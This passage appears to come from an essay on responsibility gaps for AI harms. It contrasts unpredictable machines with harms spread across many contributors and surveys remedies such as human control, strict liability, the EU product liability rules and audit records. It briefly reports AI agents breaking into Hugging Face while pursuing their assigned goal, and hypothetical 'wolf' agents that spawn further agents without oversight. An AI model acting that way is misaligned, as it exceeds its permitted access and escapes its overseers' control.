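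Company A would have a better excuse if it were sure that B would rush, because testing would then save nobody. Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B will test. In millions, A expects to earn 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* if it rushes and 3*q* if it tests, so testing costs it 1 + *q*. Suppose the injuries are as bad as a loss of 10 million. Testing prevents them only if B tests too, so it saves the villagers 10*q* on average, which is more than it costs A whenever *q* is greater than 1/9. Company A would have to be at least 89% sure that B would rush to argue that testing was not worth the cost. Even then, it could have warned the villages or proposed that both companies test, which would have earned each of them 2 million more than a race.

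If earning nothing meant bankruptcy and thousands of lost jobs, the pressure might reduce A's blame, but it would hardly remove it. The problem of many hands may also recur inside each company, where hundreds of employees each did a little to bring the launch forward. Some of them may have good excuses, but if the company is a group agent, it is to blame even if few of its employees are.

### Ten million drivers

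Now suppose one route planner serves ten million car drivers, who each choose between "fastest route" and "main roads only". The fastest route saves a driver two minutes a day. One car does almost no damage to a gas main, but for every 100,000 drivers who choose the fastest route, one gas main cracks each year and injures one person. If all ten million choose it, 100 people get hurt every year.

A driver who doesn't know how many others will choose the fastest route has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference between one injury and none. Across ten million drivers, these risks add up to the full 100 injuries, just as the householders' risks added up to the dead fish when their uncertainty was spread evenly. But it is hard to blame any driver much for a risk so far below the one everybody takes by driving at all. Most drivers have also never heard of the gas mains. A public warning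 would remove the excuse of ignorance, but each driver could still say that they add very little. Dispersion therefore matters in this version, because the harm is far worse than anything any one driver did.

If the company that made the route planner knows about the mains and could take the village streets off its map, it is to blame for leaving them on, and the gap exists only among the drivers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to discussions of AI that concentrate on individual users. Their examples include proposed carbon labels to help people choose energy-efficient AI products, and calculations of the energy people use by thanking a chatbot. They accept that users bear some responsibility, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. But they argue that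 public attention is limited, so moral criticism of users tends to crowd out action against companies.

There would still be an overall responsibility gap if nobody could have known about the mains and changed the map, perhaps because the route planner was a free program that no one maintained. Krueger compares existential risk from AI to climate change. But to the extent that climate change comes from billions of small emissions, it is more like the ten million drivers than a race between a few large developers.

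### Blaming the machine for a choice made under competition

People sometimes cite a machine's unpredictability to explain a harm that came from a deliberate choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving vehicles. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

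The commentators' mistake was understandable, since they did not have these facts, but it matters for judging blame. If the vision system had failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the engineers might have had the same excuse as the engineer of the delivery van. Instead, they had removed a safety device from a vehicle on public roads, and the danger was obvious. They took the risk because of competition. That may shift some of their blame to the managers who created the pressure, but it does not make the crash unforeseeable.

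Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the crash could also count as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. In the comments, a reader objected that the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that they had to protect their jobs. The author who replied largely agreed. On the legal scale, this would be recklessness if the engineers knew that the change made a crash more likely. Leaving the brake on would have saved the pedestrian, so the case also shows that a harm can have structural causes even when one decision would have prevented it.

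Calling AI agents "rogue" can similarly hide a company's choices. Fortune (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as saying that the models that broke into Hugging Face never abandoned the goal OpenAI had set them, although they pursued it in an unexpected way.

### Blaming the system for a malfunction that people foresaw

Another mistake is to treat a foreseeable malfunction as nobody's fault because an organisation's ordinary procedures produced it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but each successful flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

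*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may be drifting towards disaster in the same way, "not through negligence or malice". It describes how pressure to release products makes caution look like an obstacle, past success makes danger look smaller, divisions within a company keep warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and outside overseers lose their independence.

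Such a drift plausibly needs no malice, but the paper's own cases make negligence hard to rule out. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but they were overruled. Boeing allowed software on the 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could start a fatal dive. Barkett and colleagues write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks", and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. The knowledge condition covers what a person should have foreseen as well as what they knew. A manager who dismisses a specific warning about a deadly fault may sincerely believe that there is no danger, but the warning is good evidence that the manager should have foreseen it.

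The excuses may be better in their third case, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators faced a combination of confusing readings that their training had not covered, and important information never reached the people who could have used it. This is more like the tunnel, where each team lacked a fact that the other had. Calling all three disasters products of an organisation's structure hides this difference and can shield a company that ignored a clear warning from blame.

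Barkett and colleagues have a good reason to play down individual wrongdoing. An organisation that looks only for bad people will miss how its routines make danger seem normal, and the next manager may repeat the mistake. But investigators can examine the routines and also ask who dismissed the warnings. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting. Departures of safety researchers and changes to safety policies could also occur in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

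### Offering one remedy for both

The race between the lorry companies shows why a remedy for unpredictable machines may do nothing about competition. Tools that make AI easier to understand might have helped the van's engineer, but they would not help the villagers, because both companies already know what their systems will do. A fine of 2.5 million for rushing would help, because testing would then always pay better. If the other company tested, a company would earn 2.5 million by rushing and 3 million by testing. If the other rushed, it would lose 1.5 million by rushing and earn nothing by testing. The same fine could not have made the van's engineer more careful.

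*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is about AI agents that hire people online for small jobs that together amount to a crime. It bases its responsibility gap on unpredictability, but it also presents many hands as "another way of conceptualising" the gap and applies the idea to groups of AI agents. In its scenario with several agents, the developer escapes liability because the agents can interact in too many ways for anybody to foresee the crime. That excuse still depends on unpredictability, because the problem of many hands is about contributions spread across many people, not many machines.

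The people the agents hire are a better example of many hands. In one scenario, separate people buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big sports event will be and get tickets for it. None of them can tell that they are helping prepare a terrorist attack. There is still no responsibility gap, because a user instructed the agent to carry out the attack. If the agent had devised the plot without being told to, both gaps might be present.

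The paper's introduction and conclusion propose strict liability for both users and the people their agents hire, at least where the risks are common knowledge. This proposal is the clearest example of how merging the two problems could do harm. Strict liability might lead a user to choose a safer agent or supervise it more closely. It would do much less good when applied to a hired worker who bought a backpack, because that worker could not have discovered the plot by taking more care. The restriction to commonly known risks helps, and the paper's detailed discussion of hired workers is more careful. It keeps the rule that an accomplice must know the essential facts of the crime, and says workers should check suspicious requests, such as one to accept a huge transfer of money.

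Merging the two problems does little harm in this paper, because most of its proposals address one or the other. For instance, it considers judging a company's state of mind by its policies and systems, since thousands of employees may each have seen only part of the work. It also compares releasing a dangerous agent to letting a wild animal escape, which is about losing control of something unpredictable.

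The way the paper counts gaps is more misleading. It reports that a party escapes liability in 9 of 20 outcomes, where each outcome is the result for one of four parties in one of five scenarios. Five of the nine are outcomes for the AI agent, which the law cannot hold liable. But if a user goes to prison for a crime, the agent's lack of liability does not create a responsibility gap.

### When the causes are entangled

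Someone who studies structural risk could reply that separating the two gaps is also misleading, because in real cases each cause contributes to the other. A company in a race may release a system it has barely tested, so nobody knows what the system will do. A government that distrusts a rival may rush untested AI into its own defences, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. An investigator who considered only one cause would miss either the race that left the machine untested or how little any contributor could foresee. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a structural perspective is meant to recognise that many risks have interrelated causes and may depend on one another. Shah and colleagues also expect many real cases to mix their categories.

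The reply is right about prevention. Anybody who wants to forecast or reduce such a risk has to study the whole loop, because a change in one part affects the others. But it is sometimes possible to judge an excuse even when causes are entangled. Suppose a company can release a system after a year of testing, with a 1% chance of a serious failure, or release it immediately, with a 10% chance. Assume that testing removes some failures and never adds any. The company rushes to beat a competitor, and the system fails in a way nobody there had foreseen. There is a 90% chance that testing would have prevented this failure. The machine did surprise the company, but probably only because the company chose to skip the testing.

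Judging excuses is much harder when a loop runs for years and involves many governments and companies. Kilian describes how distrust between the United States and China led to American restrictions on chip exports, which set off a black market in advanced chips and accelerated China's own chip industry. A long series of such moves could end with one country's AI misreading a radar signal and starting a battle. Thousands of officials, executives and engineers would have contributed, each responding to what others had done, and none could have predicted the result. The substitution test, which replaces them all with one careful person, tells us little about what anyone in the real race should have done, because a person who controlled both countries would have no rival to fear and the race would never have started. It may be more useful to examine particular decisions within the race, such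 as who connected an untested system to the weapons and what they knew about it.

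## Remedies for harm that nobody could predict

The engineer of the delivery van has an excuse because nobody could have known that reflections on wet tarmac would make it swerve. One response is to give people in her position some of the control and knowledge she lacked, so that the next one has less of an excuse. Another is to accept the excuse and give the pedestrian something that does not depend on blaming anyone, such as money or an explanation.

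### Meaningful human control

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it usually meant that an operator, such as a military commander, should be able to steer the machine. But even an operator with a stop button and a legal duty to use it may be unable to keep up with a machine that decides quickly and uses more information than a person can take in. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a broader theory, which Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

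Tracking, which concerns the control condition, requires the whole system (the machine and the people and organisations around it) to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The machine itself need not understand those reasons. Tracing, which mostly concerns the knowledge condition, requires that, for each of the system's relevant actions, at least one person involved in its design or use knows well enough what the system can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

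Some cars drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when the system cannot cope. If the driver has never practised this, tracing fails, because the designers know the car's limits but are not driving, and the driver does not know them. After a crash, people may scapegoat the driver or find that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want companies to prevent both outcomes by matching the car to its drivers' actual abilities.

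Tracking also draws attention to people who never touch the controls. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the operator in the car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state's authorities may also share the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation. Uber wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and the authorities allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

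The theory is less clearly useful in the pedestrian's case. The van's engineer knew its abilities as well as anybody could and accepted her role, so she seems to satisfy tracing. If tracking requires the van to respond properly to everything it meets, the van failed, but nobody could have known this beforehand, and meeting the requirement for certain would have meant keeping the van off the road. If tracking only requires the van to respond reliably, the van passed, and the responsibility gap for the pedestrian's broken leg remains.

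Making the van's software easier to explain would help the engineer predict harm only if the explanation came beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a very complex system may be understandable only after the event, to a few experts with plenty of time. An explanation at that point would help her answer the pedestrian's questions, but not predict the harm.

The bridge fails both conditions, even though its program is predictable. The wait was meant to let people get off, but it no longer responded to that purpose, and no one person both understood the whole program and had the job of answering for it. Applying the theory would have meant appointing such a person, which might well have saved the old man. The theory would not help with the river, because control over a single can does not protect the fish.

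### Limits on where a machine may go

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some machines cannot be under meaningful human control. They think a self-driving car might be under such control if it has its own lane and signs it can read. A weapon on a present-day battlefield typically would not be, and neither would a system that reprograms itself when nobody can show that the changes follow its designers' reasons.

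A limit on use can protect people from dangers that nobody has identified. A rule that kept driverless vans off wet roads would have spared the pedestrian, although whoever wrote it would have known nothing about reflections. Such a rule can be better than either banning the vans or letting them go anywhere. Suppose the vans would injure 240 people on wet roads and 60 on dry roads, while human drivers would injure 150 on wet roads and 350 on dry roads. Using vans everywhere would injure 300 people and using human drivers everywhere would injure 500, but using vans on dry roads and human drivers on wet ones would injure 210.

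These limits can also make somebody culpable. A company that sends its vans out in the rain despite the rule cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody foresaw the reflections, because it knowingly took the risk the rule was meant to prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar argument about a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission where it unlawfully kills civilians. But a company that follows the rule and whose van injures someone on a dry road is as blameless as the engineer. Limits therefore make autonomy gaps rarer but do not fill those that remain.

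When many people contribute to a harm, limiting what each person does may not prevent it. If a rule allowed each of the thousand editors to trim no more than a hundredth of a second from the wait, they could all obey it and the old man would still fall. The harbour authority would need to set a minimum for the total wait.

### Paying without fault

Strict liability removes the knowledge condition, so an engineer's inability to predict a harm still excuses them from blame but doesn't affect who pays for it. The law applies this rule to dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and sometimes to the owners of livestock. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, finds the comparison with livestock especially relevant because livestock, like unpredictable machines, can do damage without anyone directing them.

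Besides compensating the injured, strict liability can give a company a reason to look for dangers that nobody yet knows about. Suppose the fleet's owner could spend €4 million on studying unusual road conditions and expects this to prevent 100 of the 300 injuries, though it doesn't know which flaws the research will find. No other company does such research, so a court would not call the owner careless for skipping it. If the owner pays only when it is at fault, the research saves it nothing in compensation, but if it must pay €50,000 for every injury, it can expect to save €5 million, which is more than the research costs.

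Goetze objects that strict liability "solves the wrong problem". It determines who should pay, but not how anyone should judge the person who pays or how the pedestrian should treat her. The objection is right about culpability, but someone who cannot work because of a broken leg may care more about the money.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more practical worry, which they call "legal solutionism". Liability without fault can draw attention away from preventing harm, and a rich company may simply pay. Such liability also does nothing about risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. The strength of the first objection depends on how much the company must pay. At €10,000 an injury, the research would save the fleet's owner only €1 million and would not be worth its cost.

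Removing the requirement of fault helps less when many people contribute to a harm, because ignorance may not be the main problem. When 950 households pour paint into the river, a householder can argue, even under strict liability, that her paint made no difference. A court could adopt a broader test of causation that counts every household's contribution, but it would still have to decide how much each household owes for the damage.

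Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. The employer need not be at fault, but the employee must have done something wrong. If a human driver carelessly mounts the pavement, her employer pays. On the standard view of AI systems, the driverless van cannot be careless, and the engineer took every care, so there is no wrong for which anyone else could be liable. A legislature could tell courts to judge the van as if a person had been driving it. Courts would then face the problem Königs found in Himmelreich's definition, since a careful human driver might also have had an excuse for swerving. In the bridge case, if no editor was careless, vicarious liability likewise gives the old man no claim against the harbour authority that employed the editors.

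### The European Union's new rules

The most important new law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products released on that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one, so the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

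The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after release, but not if the defect is due to software they still control, for instance because they can update it. As far as compensation is concerned, this deals with much of Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning.

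An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard when the product is a neural network. The directive therefore tells courts to presume a defect in several situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

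If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, courts also presume that the defect caused the damage. They can presume the defect, the causal link or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The pedestrian would probably benefit from the third rule in the list, since a van that mounts the pavement looks like an obvious malfunction.

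The presumptions help with evidential and legal gaps, but one of the manufacturer's defences reopens the autonomy gap. Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is very close to the engineer's excuse, though it may be narrower, because it depends on what was discoverable and not on how carefully she looked. Anybody who had driven the van past the same reflections would have seen it swerve, so a court might decide that the defect was discoverable. The engineer could reply that nobody had any reason to run that test. The text does not settle which of them is right, and how much the directive helps people injured by machines that nobody could predict depends on the answer.

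The answer will also vary between countries, because the directive lets governments exclude the defence under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A pedestrian injured because of an undiscoverable defect in a van would therefore be entitled to compensation in Helsinki but might not be in Hamburg.

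#### What the directive does for many hands

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can settle the shares among themselves. For example, if a defective vision program made the van swerve, the pedestrian could claim from the manufacturer of either the van or the program, without having to work out which contributed more.

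This rule works only if each company is already liable. Suppose the thousand editors of the bridge program were separate firms, each supplying one pause. A pause that is a hundredth of a second shorter is hardly defective in itself, so the firms would probably owe nothing. The harbour authority might owe everything, because people are entitled to expect time to get off a bridge, and the directive also covers those who develop software for their own use. That would be good for the old man, provided that running the bridge counts as a commercial activity, but it would not settle who is to blame.

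Other people would get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property except property used only for work, and the loss of data never used for work. The executive kept waiting by the lift in Matthias's example suffered none of these. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the swimmer whose eyes were burned by chlorine would probably have no claim against the makers of the free program.

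#### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

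The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for fault-based claims. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to show that someone's fault had led to a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters most to people harmed by carelessness that they cannot prove caused their injury. The proposal would have done little for the pedestrian, because she would still have had to show fault and the engineer was not at fault.

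### Dogs, foxes and wolves

In the United States, the dispute is over how far liability should extend to companies that develop AI models. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned in 2015 that American law's usual assumptions about what a defendant could foresee might not fit systems with emergent behaviour. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California avoids this difficulty by arguing that the company could foresee the harm.

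*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems by how risky they are and by whether anybody can be held accountable for them. The proposal draws on medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed.

| | Low risk | High risk |
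|---|---|---|
| Somebody is accountable | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Pit bull: software that helps rank emergency patients |
| Nobody is clearly accountable | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents without oversight |

The Pomeranian is based on a real chatbot, MyCity, which New York launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written these answers, but under the proposal the companies or agencies behind such a system must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. Like strict liability, this applies whether or not they foresaw the particular answer.

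The proposal is useful where an owner exists, but the bottom row of the table combines two reasons why nobody can be held accountable. The fox has no clear owner because thousands of people have changed it, which is a problem of many hands, while the wolf has none because it has escaped everyone's control. Shutting down a wolf would prevent further harm, but it would not compensate the people it had already hurt. Someone harmed by a fox would need to know which developers should pay, and medieval law provides no way to decide that. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain would still allow claims against a creator who shared a malicious model on purpose or was extremely careless.

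Farrar presents the break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI had launched those agents and was running them on its own tests, so by the proposal's second criterion they look more like pit bulls that had escaped their owner's control. If a company could have its agents declared wolves after they escaped, it could avoid paying for the harm they caused.

### Taking responsibility at will

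The remedies so far impose something on people from outside, but perhaps somebody could volunteer instead. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a commander accept responsibility, including blame and punishment, in advance for whatever her robots do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so her declaration cannot make blame appropriate if she is not at fault, and it adds nothing if she is, because she is already to blame.

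Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, so Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict criminal liability. Kiener answers that such offences are normally minor and carry little stigma, whereas a commander would be convicted of something like a massacre. The more freedom she has to refuse liability in individual cases, the less the arrangement can guarantee that anybody will be responsible, although letting her choose might seem fairer.

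In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) defends a more modest version. He argues that taking responsibility may be a "normative power", an ability to change what one owes others simply by saying so, as people do when they promise. The responsibility they take on in this way is answerability. The engineer could tell the pedestrian, "I will answer for this", and would then owe her an explanation and perhaps an apology.

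Kiener builds on an account of promises by the philosopher David Owens. A man who promises to help a friend move house gives her control over his obligation, since only she can release him from it. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in such control. Kiener argues that injured people have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want somebody to owe them one, because otherwise the injury resembles a natural misfortune and they are only its passive victims. A stranger cannot satisfy this interest, so Kiener gives the power only to people involved in developing or using the system. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, he lets them exercise this power after the harm.

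Someone might object that if the pedestrian's interest is so important, it should create the duty without any declaration. Kiener replies that an interest in being owed a duty cannot create that duty. However much a man wants his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, the neighbour is not obliged. The reply is sound, but it is in tension with Kiener's view that people like the blameless lorry driver are answerable whether or not they volunteer. If he is right about the driver, the van's engineer already owes the pedestrian an explanation, and her declaration can only make that duty more definite.

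The power to take responsibility is more useful in the bridge case, where it would give the old man one person to ask instead of a thousand. Kiener suggests that taking responsibility could also transfer it to one main holder from a group whose members each have at most a marginal share. An editor who volunteered could read the log, add up the pauses and tell the old man how the wait fell to 10 seconds.

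People might not volunteer to answer for such harm, so Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which he thinks is fairer than making blame or punishment a condition. Thompson warned that volunteering could cut short the search for anyone at fault, and organisations would also have to prevent this.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze thinks engineers can have a duty to take responsibility even if they do not volunteer. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though the parents did nothing wrong. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

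Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", in which it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents shaped the child, who nevertheless acts independently. Developers likewise choose a machine's training data, set its rewards and decide when its training is complete, so their intentions still influence what it does. When it causes harm, they have reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, explaining, compensating the victim and correcting the system.

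The engineer's agency may not be unclear in this way, since everybody knows exactly what she did and did not do. But Goetze's view does not depend on her being secretly to blame. It uses a practice that people already follow with children and pets to explain why she would seem callous if she told the pedestrian that the accident had nothing to do with her.

Neither Kiener nor Goetze closes the gap in culpability. Kiener limits the power he describes to answerability, and Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame. Whether they close a responsibility gap in Da Silva's sense depends on what people intuitively demand. Those who want an account of what happened and some help may be satisfied. Lima and colleagues' participants rated the demand for a justification far above blame, which suggests that this is often what people want, at least from those who advise on bail. But the families of the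 surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example might still want someone to blame.

Goetze lists the dilution of responsibility in large teams and the unpredictability of machines as causes of the responsibility gap, and offers entanglement as an answer to both. It works better for the lone engineer than for members of a large team. Goetze holds that a strong entanglement creates an obligation, while a weak one creates only a reason that other considerations can outweigh. The strength depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity. The engineer designed, built and trained her van, and may well think of it as her life's work. A bridge editor who once shortened one pause has only a faint connection to the old man's fall. All thousand editors could have some reason to apologise to him without any of them being obliged to.

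## Remedies for harm to which many people contributed

The bridge editors have three excuses: each edit was too small to matter, no one person knew about all the edits, and nobody had the job of checking the total wait. A remedy for a many-hands gap has to remove at least one of these excuses, or get the old man money or an explanation despite them. Most remedies address only one or two of the excuses, and few would have helped the pedestrian.

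### Giving somebody the job in advance

The search for whoever designed a faulty organisation often leads back to many people, so Thompson proposes that organisations appoint overseers to monitor their structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If the overseers neglect this job, everybody will know whom to blame for the next disaster, however many people contribute to it.

Overseers must be free from outside pressure and know the organisation well, so that they cannot use compulsion or ignorance as an excuse. The two requirements can conflict, because much of the useful knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

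Thompson's examples include the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers. The people on the rig did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies oversaw drilling, but none had overall authority, and the main one had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. The government later split that agency into three. Thompson would add a council of citizens, because experts who regulate an industry tend to share its outlook. He admits that this responds to the problem of many hands by involving more people, but the council would have a single task and no conflicting interest. He is warier of having overseers oversee other overseers, since that could continue indefinitely.

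Appointing an overseer works best for tasks that belong to nobody, such as checking the bridge's total wait. It also helps when knowledge is divided, since the overseer can collect what other people know. The river households have no organisation that could appoint one.

An overseer would not have prevented the pedestrian's broken leg, because the overseer would have read a year of good test results and approved the delivery van. Oversight could have worked for the three swimming pools if an overseer had collected the overdose reports from all three towns.

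### Recording who did what

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a much more elaborate record than the bridge's log, which lists every edit. Theirs is for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message includes its author's digital signature, references to the earlier messages it acts on and the change it should bring about. The system regularly seals the record with a cryptographic summary, so that nobody can alter or delete a message unnoticed. After an accident, software discards the commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then reruns the events without particular commands to see which ones mattered.

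The software assigns each party a degree of responsibility. In simple cases this is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group of acts, including one of the party's own, whose removal would have prevented the harm. Undoing 400 of the thousand bridge edits would have restored a wait of 14 seconds, so each editor's degree is 1/400. If only 601 people had trimmed their pauses, undoing any one edit would have been enough, and each editor's degree would be 1. The thousand editors' degrees add up to 2.5, since degrees are not shares of a fixed total.

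Du and Chen's system finds a party with a high degree at fault only if that party's own recorded conduct also broke a registered duty. The bridge editors had no duty to check the total, so the system would report that a thousand people were involved and nobody was at fault. This result describes the many-hands gap accurately but does not close it. The system would also find the van's engineer not at fault if she had met every registered duty.

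Such a record is more useful when knowledge is divided or when a culprit is hiding. Du and Chen tested it on teams of language models that solved mathematics problems together. In 138 of 145 failures, the cause included both a model that made a mistake and another that had a duty to combine the answers properly. A method that names a single culprit misses one of these models. It may also name a culprit when nobody is at fault. Language models acting as judges did this in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

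A record cannot settle what people's duties ought to be. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases. A record also omits what people arrange elsewhere. When 31% of the coordination took place off the record, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible. The method does not cover harm that builds up without a definite event, and the time it needs doubles with each additional candidate cause. So far the evidence comes from simulations and software, not physical robots.

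Many of the parties in these tests are also machines. On the standard view of AI systems, a language model is not culpable even if it broke its duty, so finding a breach can only suggest which people to question.

### Joining or dividing liability

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, a rule known as joint and several liability. The rule protects the injured person if one company goes bankrupt, but a company that contributed little may end up paying the full amount.

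The Supreme Court of California divided liability instead in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that her mother's use of the drug DES during pregnancy had caused her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not discover which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

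Suppose three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of such a market, and the damages are $10 million. The table shows the payments in millions of dollars, assuming that firms held jointly liable split the damages among themselves in proportion to their market shares.

| | 50% firm pays | 30% firm pays | 20% firm pays | Injured person receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all firms solvent | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
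| Joint and several, largest firm bankrupt | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Market share, largest firm bankrupt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The rules differ only when a firm cannot pay. The other firms then bear the loss under joint and several liability, while the injured person bears it under market-share liability.

Market-share liability is fairer over many cases than it looks in a single case, where two of the three firms pay for pills they did not make. If 100 people have the same injury and damages, the largest firm probably made the pills for about 50 of them, and paying those 50 in full would cost it $500 million. It would pay the same total by paying $5 million in each of the 100 cases.

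*Sindell* is often useful in discussions of many hands, but strictly it concerns a gap in evidence, because one company made the pills that Sindell's mother took and the difficulty was finding out which. The river is a true case of small effects, and a similar rule could work there. If 950 households pour paint and restocking the fish costs €9,500, each household could owe €10. A householder could no longer avoid paying by arguing that her own can made no difference. Kagan's objection to equal division was about deciding how to act, and it has less force against a way of splitting a bill. The main difficulty is practical, since collecting €10 from each of 950 households might cost more than it raised. A small charge on every can of paint would be cheaper to collect.

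Neither rule helps with the van. Everybody knows whose van it was, and the engineer has nobody to share the cost with. Both rules settle who pays only once there are grounds for liability, and an unforeseeable swerve might not provide them.

In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) propose a way to make such grounds easier to establish. They argue that designing, deploying and using a complex technology are overlapping activities, so several parties usually have some influence over what happens. They want the law to presume that each party is liable unless it proves that it had no control at all. Each liable party would then pay in proportion to its control. Some duties could also be partial. For example, an engineer who noticed a danger she could not fix would only have to report it.

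The duty to report suits cases where knowledge is divided, because it gets a warning to someone who can act on it. It would not have saved the old man, since no editor noticed anything to report. The presumption of liability would help him more, because each editor controlled one pause and so might owe a thousandth of his medical bills. But Custers and colleagues admit that companies might respond by avoiding knowledge of a technology's risks, so they could later deny having had control.

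Payment in proportion to control could be worse for the pedestrian than strict liability. The engineer had little control over the swerve, so she might owe only a small part of the damages, and the pedestrian would bear the rest. Custers and colleagues accept that there may still be nobody liable for the behaviour of highly autonomous systems. They suggest that liability could then depend on who benefits from the technology. That would make the engineer pay, but for a reason unrelated to the number of people involved.

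### Blaming the organisation

If the harbour authority employs all thousand editors and is a group agent in List's sense, it may be to blame even though none of them is. Its staff together had all the information about the pauses, and it could have told somebody to add them up. An American appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), when it approved a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. Not every court agrees. Like the one-person swap in the substitution test, this reasoning removes the excuses of divided knowledge and unassigned tasks, as long as the people belong to one organisation.

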